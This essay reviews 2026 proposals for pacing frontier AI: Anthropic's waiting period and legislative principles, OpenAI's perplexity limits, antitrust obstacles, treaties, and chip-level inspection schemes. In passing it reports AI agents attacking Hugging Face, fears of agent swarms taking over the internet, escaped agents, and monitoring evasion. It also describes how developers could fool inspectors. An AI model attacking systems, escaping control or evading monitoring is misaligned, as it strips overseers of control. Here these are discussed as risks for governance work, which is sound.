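In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it more exactly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

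In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, but he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

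His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take in order. First, each developer admits embedded evaluators, who can verify any later promise to slow down. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

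In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly they could use AI to improve AI, so that full recursive self-improvement never begins, and control the overall pace of frontier development. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

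Anthropic has already acted alone on some of this. Besides admitting evaluators, it promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this waiting period could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's main reasons, quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), were to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment".

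The postponement is a real sacrifice, because six weeks is a little under half of the 93 days by which the best open model trailed in early December. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their offer price the week before, rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

The waiting period is much weaker. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who ridicules the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), supposes for argument's sake that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days in total, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Both totals assume that researchers couldn't do other useful work in the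 meantime. Anthropic fairly describes its version as an experiment and a first small step, but the wait would have to be several times longer to provide the year that Amodei hopes for.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of rule in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The rule would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles, that the limits can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer must show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

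A limit on AI defined relative to human capability leaves room for transhumanist goals. If brain implants made people more capable, the limit would rise too. A successionist, however, could accept a 14-day wait but not a permanent rule that AI must stay within a set distance of human capability.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI draws most of its intelligence from one simple process, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well it does so. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its loss L is the average of −ln p over all N tokens:

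**L = −(1/N) Σ ln p, and perplexity = eᴸ**

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss on this test at about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of almost exactly 2, and thinks the necessary advances are conceivable as soon as 2027.

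He proposes that developers commit not to cross a shared limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. One such milestone would be finding a way to replace today's method of reading a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable.

A limit on perplexity wouldn't become outdated as training gets more efficient, as a compute threshold does, because a developer that trains more efficiently would reach the limit sooner and have to stop there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He credits OpenAI with publishing its figures to its own real disadvantage, since rivals can now see where it stands.

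But Altman and Brockman have offered a candidate for only one of the four things conditional restraint needs. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning done after initial training. Developers can change the number by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. And a cap would lead them to focus more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

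Strong evidence supports the first objection. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, collects Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, along with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss after initial training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

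GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but is less capable than o1 and o3, which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train to reason. A cap set at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The naval treaty had the same problem with cruisers.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, so two years under the cap would still produce roughly one year's worth. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly, and developers would surely put more effort into later training if it were the only way they could improve their models.

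Companies' scores aren't comparable either, because each developer tests on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.75. The second would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.76, while the first would appear far from it.

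Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve the token problem. An independent evaluator could solve the other problem by testing every developer's model on the same secret text. Kaplan's main objection is harder to answer, and he wants to track several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements", so the two companies are closer than the exchange suggests, though they still have to agree on a number.

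### Limiting the effort instead of the result

Developers could instead agree to spend less on making AI more capable. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of pacing. Input limits restrict resources such as compute, safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before continuing, and speed limits cap how much progress a developer can make at a time. OpenAI has proposed a safety gate, and Anthropic's waiting period is a simple speed limit. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, which would be an input limit if Meta committed to it.

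Leicht considers input limits easy to measure but also easy to game, because a developer can relabel its research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to make relabelling harder. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does as work on capabilities. They exclude some safety research and product work so that companies can keep doing it, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They also exclude anything that uses little compute, so their definition would probably catch a disguised training run but not a brilliant idea that needs hardly any.

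### Competition law

Even if rival companies agreed on a measure, American law might forbid them from carrying it out. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that jointly delay their products are restricting output. The maximum criminal penalties are $100 million for a company and ten years in prison for an individual, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

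Safety is a weak defence in American antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled.

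A president's approval does not protect companies from antitrust law either. The Supreme Court decided in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had encouraged it, because no statute had authorised the scheme. Six companies meet under the White House accord to develop common standards, but the accord therefore gives them no immunity if those standards turn into an agreement to slow AI development.

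Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's wish for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Without an exemption, each company may still decide on its own to slow down, publish its measurements, and join the others in lobbying for a law. Shared testing methods are also much easier to defend in court than an agreed pace of development. A statute that required every developer to wait 90 days would remove the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing among themselves. Short of a new statute, the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a legal defence. Officials used it for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

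### Who gains when everyone slows down

Karpf objects that the companies shouldn't be setting the pace at all. He grants that Amodei's three steps sound appealing in the abstract, but argues that each would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. He adds that without state backing, embedded evaluators, who might earn a fifth of what a company's staff earn, will either be outmatched or end up applying for jobs there.

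Amodei gives this argument some support by writing that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its design. If the leader is three months ahead and everyone's progress slows to half speed, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's current capability. If everyone must instead stop at a fixed ceiling, the follower catches up three months after the leader reaches it. A leader should therefore prefer a speed limit, while a follower should prefer a ceiling, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed the kind that suits them.

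That may be a coincidence, and Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it burdens the leader more than the companies behind it. Both companies have also invited the public to overrule them. Amodei's five principles are meant for legislation, and OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Karpf's deeper point still holds, because a company that drafts the law it asks for has too much influence over it. A legislature can remedy this by taking the companies' data and rejecting their preferred numbers where it sees fit.

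### What governments have agreed

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States and China, which have nearly all frontier computing power. The Paris Call therefore lacks both the members and the measurable commitments it would need to bind frontier developers.

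Two weeks later, United Nations (UN) Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Altman had told the Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can impose rules. The United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution, so any UN framework would restrain them only with their consent.

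The American and Chinese governments have made a modest start. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It wouldn't limit what either side may build, and each would still have to trust the other's account of what had happened.

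Amodei wants Washington to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping US export controls. These aims conflict, because China would be accepting a limit from a rival that is also trying to keep it behind. China might refuse a rule that made its lower rank permanent, as Japan did in the 1930s. It would more readily accept a limit that allowed it to catch up, but winning support for that in Washington would be much harder.

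### Proposals for a treaty or a ban

Other proposals would stop development instead of slowing it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. None of the chief executives of the largest developers signed. The statement is a single sentence and doesn't specify at what point a developer would have to stop or who would enforce the ban.

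Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A limit this low could still work if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed to build dangerous AI, but it would also subject many universities and ordinary companies to inspection.

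*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, criticises Amodei's second step, arguing that if the risks are as large as he says, rules must cover more than a few friendly countries. The essay calls for a UN process on verification before the next major leap in capability, and for a body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It would give a central role to the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks, which have the least power to insist on a say despite having the best claim to one. Lifland and colleagues would start with American rules that could later grow into an international agreement.

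### How inspectors could check a training limit

Satellites can find large data centres, but a treaty also needs to establish what the chips inside are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but the owner can't change it afterwards.
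2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors choose a short stretch of the run, repeat it on hardware they trust, and check that the result matches both the record and the fingerprints.
3. Inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a small number of chips to have a good chance of detecting a forbidden run. If a developer uses a share f of its chips for the run and inspectors check k chips at random, their chance of finding at least one chip used for it is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Checking 60 chips gives a 95% chance when f is 5%, and checking about 300 gives the same chance when f is 1%.

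Nobody has shown that the whole system works on a frontier cluster. Today's chips don't keep such fingerprints, and a state might be able to tamper with chips that did. Large runs are hard to repeat exactly because small rounding differences build up. The third part of the system depends on knowing where the chips are, and smugglers have already moved large numbers of them into China. A developer would also have to let inspectors, perhaps from a rival state, handle data and methods worth billions.

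Inspectors may also struggle to tell reinforcement learning from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers in both cases. A limit on perplexity would not restrict this stage of training. A run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five days on Colossus 2, so inspectors who visited every three months could find the breach only after the model existed. They would need a continuous record and the power to act on it within days.

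Perplexity itself is easier to verify in one way, because an evaluator can test a finished model in hours. But a developer could show the evaluator a weaker model than its best, so the test would be useful evidence only if inspectors could also account for most of the developer's compute.

### The case against slowing down

Many people oppose any slowdown because it would harm the sick and the poor. Amodei shares their premise. He thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable only a few years later. Altman and Brockman also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and say competition gives people choice and prevents a concentration of power. A pact among a few companies to slow down could reduce that choice and make power more concentrated.

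Others worry about who would take the lead if democracies slowed down. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries will shape the rules and norms that govern AI. It considers their compute advantage substantial and says their main task is to avoid squandering it. If a slowdown let an authoritarian state build superintelligence first, that state might use it for surveillance and repression that no later agreement could undo. People can hold this view without thinking AI is safe, as long as they think it would be more dangerous under authoritarian control.

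Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would fade as it caught up. Leicht thinks America's lead is now large enough that Congress might restrain American developers with or without a deal with China. Measured by open models, that lead is only a few months, which is enough for a six-week delay but not a two-year one.

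A developer that refuses to join would gain most from an agreement among the others. A commercial developer has reasons to join, since it doesn't lose customers when its competitors delay too. A mission-driven lab might see the agreement as an opportunity, because each month the others wait raises its chance of being first. Its founder could still join out of fear of a catastrophe, but if the founder declined, the other companies could do little except start racing again. A treaty could bind the lab only through the state where it operates, and that state would have to be willing to inspect the lab and cut off its access to chips.
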